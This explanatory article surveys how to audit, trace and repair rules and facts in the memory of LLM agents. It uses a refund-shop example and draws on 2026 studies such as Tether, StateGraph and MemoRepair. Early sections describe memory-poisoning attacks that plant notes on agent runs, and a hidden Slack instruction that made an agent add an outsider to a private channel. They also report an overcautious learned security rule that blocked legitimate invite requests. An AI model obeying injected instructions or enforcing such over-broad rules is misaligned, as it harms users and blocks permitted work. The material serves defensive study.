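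The researchers tested two systems that build skills this way. AutoSkill retrieves the skills that seem relevant to a task, while Trace2Skill loads its skills in advance. An attack counts as successful when the agent makes the error the attacker intended.

| Task | AutoSkill: accuracy before and after | AutoSkill: attack success | Trace2Skill: accuracy before and after | Trace2Skill: attack success |
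|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 94%, 24% | 74% | 92%, 13% | 71% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 80%, 58% | 18% | 79%, 4% | 96% |
| Writing data-analysis code | 54%, 44% | 31% | 54%, 36% | 37% |

The effect grew with the number of runs. When Trace2Skill had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, the attack succeeded in 23.5% of cases with five runs, 73.5% with ten and 95.7% with fifteen. A check on any single run would have found a correct result.

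The attacker needs unusual access, since he has to influence which runs the system learns from and add notes to them. Without the notes, AutoSkill's accuracy recovered to 96% on the first task and 90% on the second but hardly changed on the third. A system that ignores outside comments on its runs would block much of this attack on the two language tasks.

### A security rule that blocks ordinary work

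A security system can also classify an attack correctly and still learn the wrong rule from it. SED (Self-Evolving Defense) studies attacks on an agent and writes rules to stop similar ones. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested SED in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. They hid an instruction in text the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly classified the run as harmful. The rule should have been to ignore membership requests from untrusted text, but SED could write a broader rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

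After one such episode, an agent using a Nemotron model completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests to invite or add people, compared with all 50 without the episode. It still completed every unrelated task. It also blocked the original attack in all 60 trials, so a test that measured only blocked attacks would have given the defence a perfect score.

Noor and Jiang tried two repairs in a second batch of runs, where the damaged agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests. Also showing the model that writes the rules a similar but legitimate request raised the share to 82%. An automatic check before storage raised it to 88%. In this check, a model generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the system narrows any rule that would reject them or that lacks a condition about who made the request. With another model, gpt-oss-120b, the share rose from 44% to 72% with the example and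 to 60% with the check. In some of the remaining failures, the rule was already correct, but the agent applied it too cautiously.

The attack can't start unless the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Three current models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from. But SED's judge misclassified some legitimate acts as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague, and those errors could produce overly strict rules even without an attacker. Noor and Jiang observed this in individual cases and did not measure how often it happens.

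### Logging the rules and ranking them

An audit starts with a log of which rules were in the prompt of each run and how the run ended. The log should include successful runs because, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of agent traces, a correct answer doesn't show how memory shaped the decision. It also needs the exact wording of each rule, because a log of only whether the agent used a rule can miss a harmful change. With Trace2Skill, agents applied SkillPoison's target rule to 98.6% of sentence pairs without an attack and 99.5% with one, but accuracy fell from 79% to 4%.

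*BetaMem* (2026), a memory design for robots and other embodied agents, links each failure to the verified feedback, the tool calls, the retrieved entries and the version of the memory rules in force. It then checks, in order, whether the agent captured the relevant observation, kept it, retrieved it and used it correctly. If the agent never captured the observation, the failure is not evidence against a rule.

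A rule in the prompt may also have had no influence. In *AECG* (2026), two independent model judges can attribute a failure to a skill only if a specific clause in the skill matches something the agent did and that action contributed to the failure. The judges must consider other explanations, such as a broken tool or a poor plan, and abstain if the record is unclear.

With such a log, the shop can compare the failure rates of runs with and without each rule. The comparison suggests which rules to test first, but it can't show that a rule caused the failures. Suppose R1 were harmless and the log held these 200 runs.

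| Kind of task | Failures with R1 in the prompt | Failures without R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refund disputes | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Simple questions | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All runs | 25 of 100 (25%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The system retrieves R1 mostly for disputes, which are hard with or without it, and this confounding alone makes R1 seem to more than double the failure rate. Comparing runs within each kind of task removes the distortion here, but the shop can correct only for differences it has recorded.

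Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found the same problem in a public collection of attacks on agents. The collection's designers had put the attack in responses from outside services in 84.6% of the tasks, so that channel would account for about that share of successful attacks even if it were no weaker than the others. It accounted for 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify.

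Reading only the failures has a similar effect. In the robot study, the 14 successes on a nut-tightening task followed coordinates stored in memory just as closely as the six failures did. Someone who read only the failures would see that all six closely followed the coordinates, and might blame the coordinates.

### Replaying tasks with and without a rule

To test whether a rule causes failures, the shop can run the same task with and without the rule in the prompt, keeping everything else the same. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) does this in a simulation with pedestrians, where each recorded episode can be replayed with one decision changed to "continue". Some rules are retired because of these replays, even though a quicker judgement based on progress towards the goal had rated them as helpful.

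For R1, the shop would need a test copy of its refund system, so that no replay pays a customer twice. The other entries in the store should be the ones the agent had at the time. Neutral text of the same length should replace R1, because a shorter prompt might itself change the answer. The shop has to score each replay against the supplier's correct terms, because R1 will pass if every accepted refund counts as a success.

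Repeating a whole task is costly, and *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that two runs may later diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. It proposes returning to a single decision, editing what the model sees there, and comparing only that decision. This would suit R1, since the auditor could stop when the agent approves or rejects a refund, but not a rule whose harm appears many steps later.

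Restoring a saved state can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each one using a fixed program instead of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but 9 of the 24 states diverged from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The final scores were the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the fault. An auditor should therefore first compare an unaltered replay with the original run. Hosted models may not repeat their answers exactly, in which case the auditor needs several replays for each side of the comparison.

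Suppose the shop replays 50 tasks in pairs and gets these results.

| | Succeeds without the rule | Fails without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with the rule** | 30 | 1 |
| **Fails with the rule** | 9 | 10 |

The exact McNemar test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the ten tasks in which the two runs ended differently. If the rule had no effect, each of those ten would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is

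p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 22 / 1,024 ≈ 0.021.

The 1 and the 10 are the numbers of ways to get no tosses and exactly one toss on the rarer side, respectively. The other 40 tasks don't affect the p-value, but they help show the size of the harm. The agent failed 19 of 50 tasks with the rule and 11 without it, a difference of 16 percentage points.

This would be fairly good evidence if the shop had tested only one rule. If it tested 200 harmless rules at the 0.05 level, it should expect up to about 10 false alarms. With ten differing results per rule, the expected number is about four, because the exact test falls below 0.05 only when the split is nine to one or more uneven. Half of those false alarms would make a harmless rule look helpful.

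The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 200, so a rule's p-value has to be below 0.00025. That takes at least 13 differing results that all go the same way, and R1 would not meet that threshold. A less demanding method treats the first round as a screen and replays the flagged rules on new tasks. If ten harmless rules were flagged, a second test at the 0.05 level would leave at most one false alarm every two audits, on average. The tasks have to be new because the chance failures that got a rule flagged would otherwise count against it again.

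### Rare harm and counterexamples

Replaying past tasks can reveal only the kinds of harm that arise in those tasks. If customers return most goods within 30 days, the agent will give the right answer in nearly every replay with R1. A rule that causes one failure in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of causing any failures in 50 replays. The shop would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even if all the differing results are in the same direction, the McNemar test needs at least six of them for its p-value to fall below 0.05.

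The auditor can construct the rare case instead. In *MemHarness* (2026), a model takes a situation where a stored lesson applies and changes one fact so that the lesson no longer applies. For R1, the auditor could move a return from day 20 to day 45 and change nothing else. If the auditor has a reliable source for the right answer, one clear counterexample shows that a rule is too broad, without any statistics. Agents can also look for counterexamples before they store a rule. In the OEP tests, searching for a wider range of cases cut the attack's success rate in mathematics from 59% to 37%.

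This method depends on choosing the right fact to change, and a model with the same blind spots as the agent may miss it. For rare but serious errors, limiting what the rule can trigger is safer than relying on the audit. If a person has to confirm each refund, they may catch the first mistaken approval on day 45.

### Rules that act only together

Some rules do harm only in combination. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) studies attacks in which each stored experience is harmless on its own, but the whole set makes the agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. The same can happen by accident. Suppose the shop's agent also learned "pay approved refunds without asking a person". With R1 alone, a person would see each approval and could stop a wrong one. With the payment rule alone, the agent would pay only refunds it had approved correctly. With both rules, the agent would pay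 wrongly approved refunds without anyone noticing.

To find such a pair, the auditor has to replay each task in four versions: with neither rule, with each one alone and with both. A store of 200 rules contains 19,900 pairs, too many to test. The auditor can use the log to narrow the search to rules that appeared together in a failed run, since a run with five rules in its prompt has only ten pairs. Testing pairs can still miss some harm. The drop in safety from harmless experience grew with the number of lessons in the prompt, so the auditor should also replay some tasks with all learned rules removed.

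Duplicates cause the opposite error by making a harmful rule look harmless. If S1 still gives a 60-day window, the agent may approve the same refunds after the auditor removes R1. The auditor therefore has to remove the rule together with any entries that repeat it.

### Narrowing, suspending or retracting a rule

SED's membership rule should be narrowed rather than retracted, because it stopped a real attack as well as legitimate work. Retracting it could let the attack succeed again, while adding a condition about who made the request would keep the protection. After any such change, the auditor should rerun both the attack and the legitimate cases. *RIZZ* (2026) also limits a rule's scope, but does so when it first stores the rule. It keeps separate playbooks for individual branches of work, families of tasks and the agent as a whole, and a rule must be shown to work across branches before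 it applies widely.

A rule suspected of doing harm can be suspended, which means the system stops putting it into prompts but keeps it in the store until the replays are complete. When deciding whether to suspend a rule, the shop should weigh the harm of suspending a good rule against the harm of leaving a bad one active. If it suspends a harmless rule about refunds, the agent will ask staff a few more questions, but suspending a security rule may leave the agent exposed.

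On 10 May, the shop can retract R1 at once, without any replays, because its support depended on F1, which was wrong. Changing the 60 in R1 to 30 would create a new rule that no experience supports. The agent can look up the return window in the corrected fact entry whenever it needs it.

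## Tracing what was derived from a bad entry

Once the shop knows that F1 is wrong, it has to find everything the agent derived from F1 and decide which of those entries to keep. Computer scientists solved this problem in the 1970s and 1980s for programs that kept an exact record of their reasoning. A memory store can use the same methods if it has the dependency edges, and much recent research is about how to get them.

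### How a truth maintenance system relabels beliefs

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records which statements another program currently has reason to believe. Each statement is a node with a list of justifications. A justification names other nodes that must be believed for it to be valid. The system labels a node IN if at least one of its justifications is valid, and OUT if none is. A statement labeled OUT may still be true.

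In the shop's store, B1 ("order 17 is returnable") has one justification, which needs both F1 and F2. The summary S1 needs F1. The refund rule R1 needs three judgements, "this refund was correct", and each of those needs F1. When the shop withdraws F1, the system does the following:

1. It marks F1 as OUT.
2. It follows the links from F1 to every node whose current support includes it, and clears their labels. These are B1, S1, the three judgements and R1.
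3. It looks for cleared nodes with a justification that rests only on nodes already settled, and marks those nodes IN. It repeats this step, because each restored node may support others.
4. It marks the remaining nodes OUT.

F2 keeps its label throughout.

Clearing all the labels first prevents circular support. Suppose the agent approved a fourth refund because of R1 and then stored that refund as a second, sufficient reason for R1. A program that checked one node at a time would find that each supports the other and keep both. In Doyle's procedure, both labels are blank at step 3, so neither node can restore the other.

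A justification can also require that some node is OUT. For example, B1 might hold only while the store has no entry listing order 17 as a final sale. If the agent stores such an entry by mistake, B1 goes OUT, and retracting the entry brings B1 back. The system keeps OUT nodes and their justifications, so it can restore B1 without repeating the reasoning.

Relabelling takes time whenever a program compares different sets of assumptions. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version avoids this by storing, with each node, the sets of assumptions sufficient to derive it. If a signed contract, F3, also grants 60 days, B1's label is {F1, F2}, {F3, F2}. B1 holds if the program currently accepts every member of at least one set. When the shop stops accepting F1, no label has to change, and B1 still holds because of {F3, F2}. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

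In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their agent memory as a truth maintenance system for entries in ordinary language. They replace the two labels with four: active, needs verification, historical only, and superseded. Old entries with either of the last two labels stay available for questions about the past.

### Calculating what still has support

*Provenance Semirings*, by Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen (2007), gave database researchers a compact way to write down which entries support a conclusion. A provenance polynomial multiplies the entries that a derivation uses jointly and adds alternative derivations. If replacing a retracted entry with 0 and every other entry with 1 makes the polynomial equal 0, the conclusion loses its support.

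| Case | Support for B1 | Result of the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supplier's page gives 60 days | F1·F2 | F1 = 0 gives 0, so B1 goes |
| A signed contract, F3, also gives 60 days | F1·F2 + F3·F2 | F1 = 0 gives 1, so B1 stays |
| Someone filled in F3 from the supplier's page, P, without opening the contract | P·F2 + P·F2 = 2·P·F2 | P = 0 gives 0, so B1 goes |

The 2 in the last row is the number of ways to derive B1, not the number of independent sources. If the store lacked the edge from P to F3, it would wrongly keep B1.

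R1 has the same problem. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ stand for the records of the three refunds, R1's support is (A₁·F1)·(A₂·F1)·(A₃·F1), or A₁·A₂·A₃·F1³. The exponent shows that all three pieces of evidence for R1 use F1, so setting F1 to zero removes the rule.

A result of 1 can still leave a conflict between sources. In the second row, the contract still supports B1, but the supplier's page now gives 30 days, so someone at the shop has to decide which terms apply.

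### Why the agent misses the connection

A truth maintenance system receives each justification from the program that drew the conclusion, but an agent has to find justifications in ordinary text, such as a build log that a user pasted into a conversation. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when an agent doesn't store these justifications, and built a memory system called Tether to fix the problem.

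Their example is an assistant that publishes software. In session 1, the user pastes a list of components. A library called grouse v2 uses a model called aspen v3, which someone signed with a key called onyx v4. All three pass the assistant's checks, and it stores the results. In session 23, the user mentions a security notice saying that onyx v4 is no longer valid. In session 29, the user asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. The assistant searches its memory for grouse, finds the stored pass, and publishes the library, which would now fail the check.

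Every record was true when the assistant wrote it. The notice mentions only the key, the root of the chain, because the failure happened there, and the request mentions only the library at the other end. The assistant retrieves a few records for each, so it may never see the failure and the old result together.

A smarter model can't solve this by reasoning if the evidence isn't in its prompt. Suppose two memory stores differ only in whether they record onyx v4 as having failed. If a search for grouse returns the same records from both, the assistant will make the same decision in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. It can avoid the error only by running the check again, which memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

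### How Tether works

Wang and colleagues observe that the dependency is usually visible when the agent reaches a result, even though the later failure is not. Tether therefore stores the dependency early and uses it late:

1. **When writing:** after each session, a language model turns the conversation into short records. If a record gives the result of a check, the model also lists the exact versions on which that result depends.
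2. **When reading:** before the agent sees any records, ordinary code follows these edges through the whole store. If a passing result depends on something that has failed, however many steps away, the code presents the result as unsettled.
3. **When acting:** the agent sees that the result is unsettled and runs the check again.

The code uses the label "unsettled" because a new check might still pass. As a precaution, it also withdraws a result if the store contains a reference to a newer version of anything the result depends on, even though the older version may still be good.

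The code withdraws the results again at every read and leaves the stored records unchanged. When Wang and colleagues instead wrote the withdrawn results back into the store, the agent published 2.0% of the objects with an upstream failure, compared with 0.3% for the standard version. In the write-back version, the model that updates the store read values that did not appear in any conversation, and it more often left failed objects marked as passing.

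### What the tests found

The researchers built a test called Fallout from simulated conversations about software, research and manufacturing. The main set has 60 simulated worlds and 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an object. In 1,364 of those decisions, something upstream of the object had failed. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna wrote the memories and made the decisions, with an instruction to reuse what was already established in memory. The plain fact memory in the table is Tether without its edges.

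| Memory | Objects published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object | Checks per unaffected object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: check everything | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Plain fact memory | 62% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Fact memory that withdraws every result after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

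With plain fact memory, the error rate rose from 55% when the failure was one step away to 71% when it was three or more steps away. The agent didn't check some of the objects that memory wrongly showed as passing. It published 645 of 657 of these when its prompt held no record about the failed component, and 199 of 318 when the prompt did hold one, so seeing the failure often wasn't enough for the agent to connect it with the object.

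A larger prompt helped, but even when the models that wrote and read the fact memory could see the entire store, the agent still published 25% of the objects that had an upstream failure.

Tether used 37% fewer checks than checking everything, and the saving came almost entirely from objects unaffected by any failure. Nearly half the objects in the test had an upstream failure, so the saving would be larger where failures are rarer. Tether is only worthwhile if each check uses many tokens, because maintaining the memory also takes model calls. With twelve requests per history, the researchers put the break-even point at about 5,400 tokens per check.

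### Why some rival memories looked safe

A-Mem links related notes, and Graphiti stores facts as a graph with dates. The agent was fairly safe with both because it rechecked most objects, including those unaffected by any failure. In a separate set of 20 worlds, the researchers told the agent not to check anything that memory showed as passing. It then published 37% of the objects that had an upstream failure when it used A-Mem, 26% when it used Graphiti and 12% when it used Tether.

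A-Mem's prompts mentioned the failed component for over 99% of the affected objects, so retrieval wasn't its problem. Graphiti's problem was partly its format, which stores facts as relations between two things, whereas "this key is no longer valid" concerns only one. For 56 of 240 failures, it stored no fact about the failed object. Mem0 had the opposite weakness to the other two, because the agent relied on it more and made more errors.

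Withdrawing every result after any failure was as safe as Tether for upstream failures, but it required 32% more checks. Failures keep occurring in a real deployment, so this policy would require checking nearly everything.

### When a dependency and a result arrive separately

In the main test, the user always stated the dependencies in the same message as the request to check the objects. The 20-world set also included cases where the dependencies and the request came in separate messages. The table gives the share of objects published despite an upstream failure and the share of true edges that Tether stored.

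| When the user states the dependencies | Edges stored | Tether | Plain fact memory | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the session that checks the objects | 100% | 0.6% | 57.5% | 1.8% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% | 58.9% | 2.8% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

Tether still did much better than plain fact memory but worse than A-Mem, with which the agent checked nearly everything. Tether did worse because some of its stored chains were missing edges. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain was complete and 40 of 81 when an edge was missing.

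The edges went missing for two reasons. If the dependency came before the result, the model that wrote the memory had to retrieve the dependency when it recorded the result. It stored all 274 edges whose dependency was among the retrieved records and none of the other 52. If the dependency came after the result, the model had to add it to an existing record, but often stored the new fact without updating that record. Wang and colleagues suggest storing edges with the dependency facts as well as with the results, which would avoid the second problem.

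The shop could lose the edge from F1 to R1 in the same way if the agent doesn't have F1 in view when it writes the rule.

Weaker models also made more errors. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether published 30% of the objects that had an upstream failure, compared with 78% for plain fact memory. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 0.6% and 20%. About half of Tether's remaining errors with Qwen came from a missing edge, and the rest came from a failure that the model never recorded.

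### A test with real security advisories

The researchers also replayed 24 real advisories about software written in the programming language Go. The test used real Go libraries, which list their dependencies in a standard file, and fictional services built on those libraries. Tether recovered 332 of the 334 edges between versions.

When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a recheck, the agent with plain fact memory published 62% of the objects that depended on the vulnerable software, while the agent with Tether published none. When the user mentioned the advisory while asking for something else, both systems usually did not mark the vulnerable versions as failed, because the advisory gave only a range of version numbers. The agent then published about two-thirds of the vulnerable versions themselves.

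Tether still published none of the objects that depended on the vulnerable components, but only partly because of its edges. The store already contained a newer, repaired version of each component, which triggered the precautionary recheck. Without that rule, Tether published 54% of these objects, because edges don't help if the system hasn't recorded the failure at their root.

Across all the decisions in this replay, Tether published 5.6% of objects in error, with 0.66 checks per object. Plain fact memory published 36% in error with 0.29 checks per object, and A-Mem published 2.4% in error with 0.99.

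### Finding dependencies that nobody states

Tether's tests covered only dependencies that someone had written down. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to infer unstated ones. Yiqi Wang is also first author of the Tether and PACMI papers, so the three papers are not independent evidence for the approach.

In one example, an assistant records that a user is free on Friday afternoon, infers that a review at 3 pm is feasible, and plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts the entry that the user is free, but the user says nothing about the review.

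The StateGraph system first collects pairs of entries that might depend on each other, using cues such as a shared task, words like "because", or a tool that used one entry to produce the other. It then uses a model to judge whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. If the second would fail, the edge between them is strict. If the first only adds support, the edge is weak. If the first makes no difference, there is no edge, even if the two entries are similar.

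When an entry fails, StateGraph invalidates a second entry only if a strict edge connects the two and the second has no other current support. It marks entries with weakened support as uncertain. For B1, this means checking whether the F3·F2 term in its polynomial still holds before removing B1.

The researchers tested the system on StateChangeBench, a set of 50 cases they wrote themselves. The main measure, Impact-F1, combines the share of entries the system should have invalidated that it did invalidate with the share of its invalidations that were correct. Depth is the number of steps from the changed entry.

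| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1% | 47.2% | 30.8% |
| CUPMem, as reimplemented | 75.8% | 62.9% | 49.1% |
| StateGraph | 82.7% | 79.3% | 75.1% |

Removing StateGraph's cascade step, which follows the edges between entries, lowered its score at depth 3 or more from 75.1% to 17.9%. Removing its check for other support raised the rate at which it invalidated sound entries from 5.2% to 21.0%.

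But the evidence is thin. Each depth has only 10 to 15 cases, the researchers ran no significance tests, and their records don't show how many times they ran each system. The search for possible edges also found only 62.5% of the true ones. A missing edge lowers Impact-F1 only if it changes which entries the system invalidates, so a system can score well even if its graph is incomplete.

### Whether a complete cascade changes the answer

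Wang and colleagues tested PACMI with human-annotated dependency edges. Each of their 100 cases has a changed entry, a second entry that depends on it, and a third that depends on the second. With three questions per case, PACMI gave 3 wrong answers out of 300, compared with 11 without the cascade. This difference narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (exact McNemar test, p = 0.0574).

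The small size of the store may explain the weak result. Each case had six old entries and one new one, and the prompt had room for five. The new evidence appeared in 98.7% of the prompts, so the answering model could often infer the consequences itself. The cascade should matter more in a large store, where the new evidence may be missing from the prompt, but PACMI's test can't show this. Checking whether a question assumed something outdated had a much larger effect. On the 100 questions with outdated assumptions, PACMI made 3 errors with that check and 50 without it.

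*RECON* (Arya, 2026) is a benchmark of 24 fictional criminal, medical and financial case files, each 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. In one of its six tasks, the system being tested is given a failed piece of evidence, such as a contaminated sample, and must identify which conclusions no longer hold and which still have support from other evidence. Code produces the correct answers from the dependency graph behind each file.

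The best system that worked from the ordinary text answered 22.4% of questions correctly across all six tasks. On the cascade task alone, the memory system Supermemory scored 0.71 out of 1, three other memory systems scored 0.49 to 0.57, and the best model with the whole file in its prompt scored 0.36. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the 22.4%. The memory systems' lead is unexpected, because at least one of them, Mem0, doesn't store dependencies between premises and conclusions. A dependency graph may therefore not be the only thing that can help with cascades.

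Arya also gave models the structured graph in place of the text. They still answered only 54.6% of all questions correctly, and did worst on questions about alternative timelines and overlapping periods. In a sample of 200 questions, the majority answer of three human annotators matched the benchmark's answer 86.3% of the time. Annotators flagged 13.2% of the questions as ambiguous, mostly in the cascade and alternative-timeline tasks.

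### Checking an answer against the dependency map

Once a system has recorded which claims rest on which, ordinary code can trace those links. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that does this during a conversation. A language model converts each message into operations such as observe, support, revise or resolve. A separate program uses these operations to track every claim, the claims it rests on, and whether each still stands. Before the assistant gives an answer, the program traces the answer's claim back through these links and flags it if any claim along the way no longer stands.

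For a retraction, the program follows the edges in the other direction. The researchers tested two searches on 64 scenarios from RECON, using its correct edges. A search for direct dependents found all the dependents in 13 scenarios, and a search that followed every chain to its end found them in all 64, with no false positives.

GPT-4o also did well on this narrow task, finding the right set in all 64 scenarios when it saw only the relevant chain and in 61 when it saw the whole case structure. The program has the advantage of always giving an exact answer for the edges it has, and a search takes less than a millionth of a second. But the program can't correct a map that the language model built wrongly.

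The program flags a claim if any of its recorded supports no longer stands. If the store listed F1, F2 and F3 together as supports for B1, retracting F1 would flag B1 despite the contract. To preserve B1, the store needs a second record of it that rests only on F2 and F3. Tether has the same limit, because its edges don't distinguish alternative supports from joint requirements. Every object in its tests needed all of its components, so the distinction never arose.

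The verifier also helped models answer ordinary questions about changed facts. On a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, some of which have changed, five models answered 4% to 13% correctly with retrieval by similarity and 64% to 74% with the verifier. The updates came in structured form. On long open-ended conversations, where a model had to extract the updates, the gain was smaller: the average score rose from 0.202 to 0.249 when a premise had changed and didn't improve when every premise still stood.

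### Training a model to withdraw

Another approach is to train the model to recognise what has lost its support. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained a model to withdraw prepared actions, such as purchase orders, when the evidence or permission behind them failed. The experiment didn't involve conclusions in a memory store, but deciding which of those to retract takes similar judgement.

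Abouzahra trained four versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on simulated purchasing tasks. The trained versions made between 46% and 86% of the withdrawals that the rules required, while three general-purpose models without this training made at most 6%.

One version of the model was trained without examples in which an action kept valid support from another source. In the test, it wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 such actions, although its instructions included the rule and an example. In the notation used for B1, it treated F1·F2 + F3·F2 as if every term were necessary. The three versions trained with such examples made this mistake at most once.

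With permissions, those three versions made a different error, which was to withdraw actions that still had an independent permission. They correctly kept only 6 to 9 of 18 such actions, compared with 12 for the version trained on the original examples. They were better at withdrawing actions whose permission ended when a higher-level permission did, with 26 to 41 correct out of 55, compared with 13 for the original version. They may partly have learned to withdraw actions more often.

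Abouzahra trained each version only once, and the new examples differed from the old in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause of either change. The simulator also gave the models the dependencies between actions. With that information, the reference program computed the correct decision every time, so a team with reliable dependency records has little reason to use a trained model for the cascade.

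### Missing edges and spurious edges

If a dependency edge is missing, a false entry stays in use after the system retracts its source, while a spurious edge causes the system to withdraw a sound entry. A store that records no edges therefore keeps every false entry derived from a bad one. A policy of withdrawing everything after any failure treats every entry as dependent on every other, so it withdraws all the sound entries too.

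Wang and colleagues measured both errors by damaging Tether's edges:

| Change | Objects published despite an upstream failure | Checks per unaffected object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| 5% of edges removed | 5.8% | Not reported |
| 10% of edges removed | 10.5% | Not reported |
| 20% of edges removed | 21.2% | Not reported |
| 20% more edges, all false | 0.2–0.3% | 0.30 |

If each edge has a probability p of being missing, a chain of d edges is broken with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ. If p is 10%, the system would miss B1, which is one edge from F1, 10% of the time. A chain of two edges, from F1 through a refund to R1, would break 19% of the time. R1 has three such chains, and the system finds it if any of them is complete, so it would miss R1 only 0.7% of the time (0.19³). That figure assumes that edges go missing independently, but an agent that doesn't record the basis of one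 refund will probably omit it for all three.

False edges did little harm in this test because the agent could always run a reliable check. The shop can do the same for B1 by rereading the supplier's terms. Checking is worthwhile when p·H > c, where p is now the probability that an entry has lost its support, H is the harm of using it wrongly and c is the cost of a check. If a wrong refund costs $40 and a check costs 2 cents, the shop should check B1 whenever p is above 0.05%, so even a doubtful edge is worth following.

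Checking a learned rule may require replaying dozens of tasks, and suspending a sound security rule during the check can itself do harm. The system therefore needs better evidence for an edge before acting on it. It could use StateGraph's criterion, whether the rule would still hold without the failed entry, to decide which rules to suspend immediately and which to leave active until someone reviews them.

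## Withdrawing and rebuilding derived entries

By this point the shop has a list of the entries that depend on F1. If it corrects them one at a time, the agent can keep using the ones it hasn't reached yet, and it may rebuild one entry from another that is still wrong. MemoRepair, the system that Zhao and colleagues describe, avoids both problems by withdrawing the whole cascade before it repairs anything. The work has five steps:

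1. Take every entry in the cascade out of use, including F1.
2. Decide for each derived entry whether to recompute it, regenerate it or only remove it.
3. Rebuild the entries in order of dependency, so that each one uses only sound entries and finished repairs.
4. Test each rebuilt entry.
5. Return the entries that pass. An entry that fails stays withdrawn, and so does anything that needs it.

To recompute an entry, ordinary code repeats a fixed calculation with the new inputs. To regenerate one, a language model writes a new text from the sources that are still good. (MemoRepair also has a repair for skills trained into a model's weights, which raise separate problems.)

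### The repairs on 10 May

The agent stores the corrected 30-day window first, because the other repairs need it.

| Entry | Repair | What the repair uses | Test before the entry returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, "order 17 is returnable" | Recompute | The 30-day entry and F2 | Code repeats the date calculation and gets the same result |
| S1, the policy summary | Regenerate | A saved copy of the corrected page | Every claim in the summary matches a passage on the page |
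| The three judgements that a refund was correct | Recompute | The 30-day entry and the order records | Code compares the delivery and return dates |
| R1, "approve refunds up to 60 days" | Remove | Nothing | None |

In the new version of B1, the window for order 17 closed on 2 May. The model should rewrite S1 from the page rather than edit the old summary, because changing "60 days" to "30 days" could leave a phrase such as "two months" further down. The system removes R1 without replacing it, because nothing supports it any more.

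Until B1 is back, the agent has no stored answer about order 17 and must read the supplier's terms or ask staff. Withdrawing entries first also makes the repair slower. In MemoRepair's tests, the repair took about half as long when the system left the cascade in use, but the agent could retrieve every affected entry until the repair finished. The delay is acceptable for a refund rule, but for a security rule the shop would need a temporary substitute, such as a person who approves the actions the rule covered.

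The shop should also clear nothing beyond the cascade. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) gives a small example with two projects and a joint release that needs both. One project needs a finished implementation and the other a valid audit receipt, and each requirement has an even chance of being met. A wrong decision carries a loss of 1/4 for either project and 1/2 for the release. When a notice invalidates the receipt, an agent that keeps its old plan has an expected loss of 1/4. Correcting only the receipt reduces this to zero. Resetting both projects also prevents the bad release, but half the time the agent repeats a finished implementation, so the expected loss is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The shop would make the same mistake if it discarded F2 and looked up the delivery date again.

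### Choosing which entries are worth rebuilding

Rebuilding takes model calls and test runs, and some entries aren't worth rebuilding. MemoRepair gives each possible repair a value w and a cost c and scores it as w − λc, where λ sets how heavily cost counts. It then looks for the set of repairs with the highest total score. If a repair is in the set, every repair it needs must be in the set too.

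Suppose the store also held T1, a reply template that the agent wrote from S1, and the shop assigned these values and costs.

| Repair | Value | Cost | Also needs | Score with λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.7 |
| S1 | 1 | 5 | – | −0.5 |
| T1 | 3 | 2 | S1 | 2.4 |

The best choice is to rebuild all three entries, for a total score of 2.6. S1 isn't worth rebuilding alone, but T1 depends on it, and the two together score 1.9.

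Comparing every combination is easy with three repairs and hopeless with a hundred. Zhao and colleagues show that the choice is equivalent to a known problem, the minimum cut, which computers solve quickly. Picture a network of pipes between a source and a drain:

- A pipe leads from the source to each repair with a positive score.
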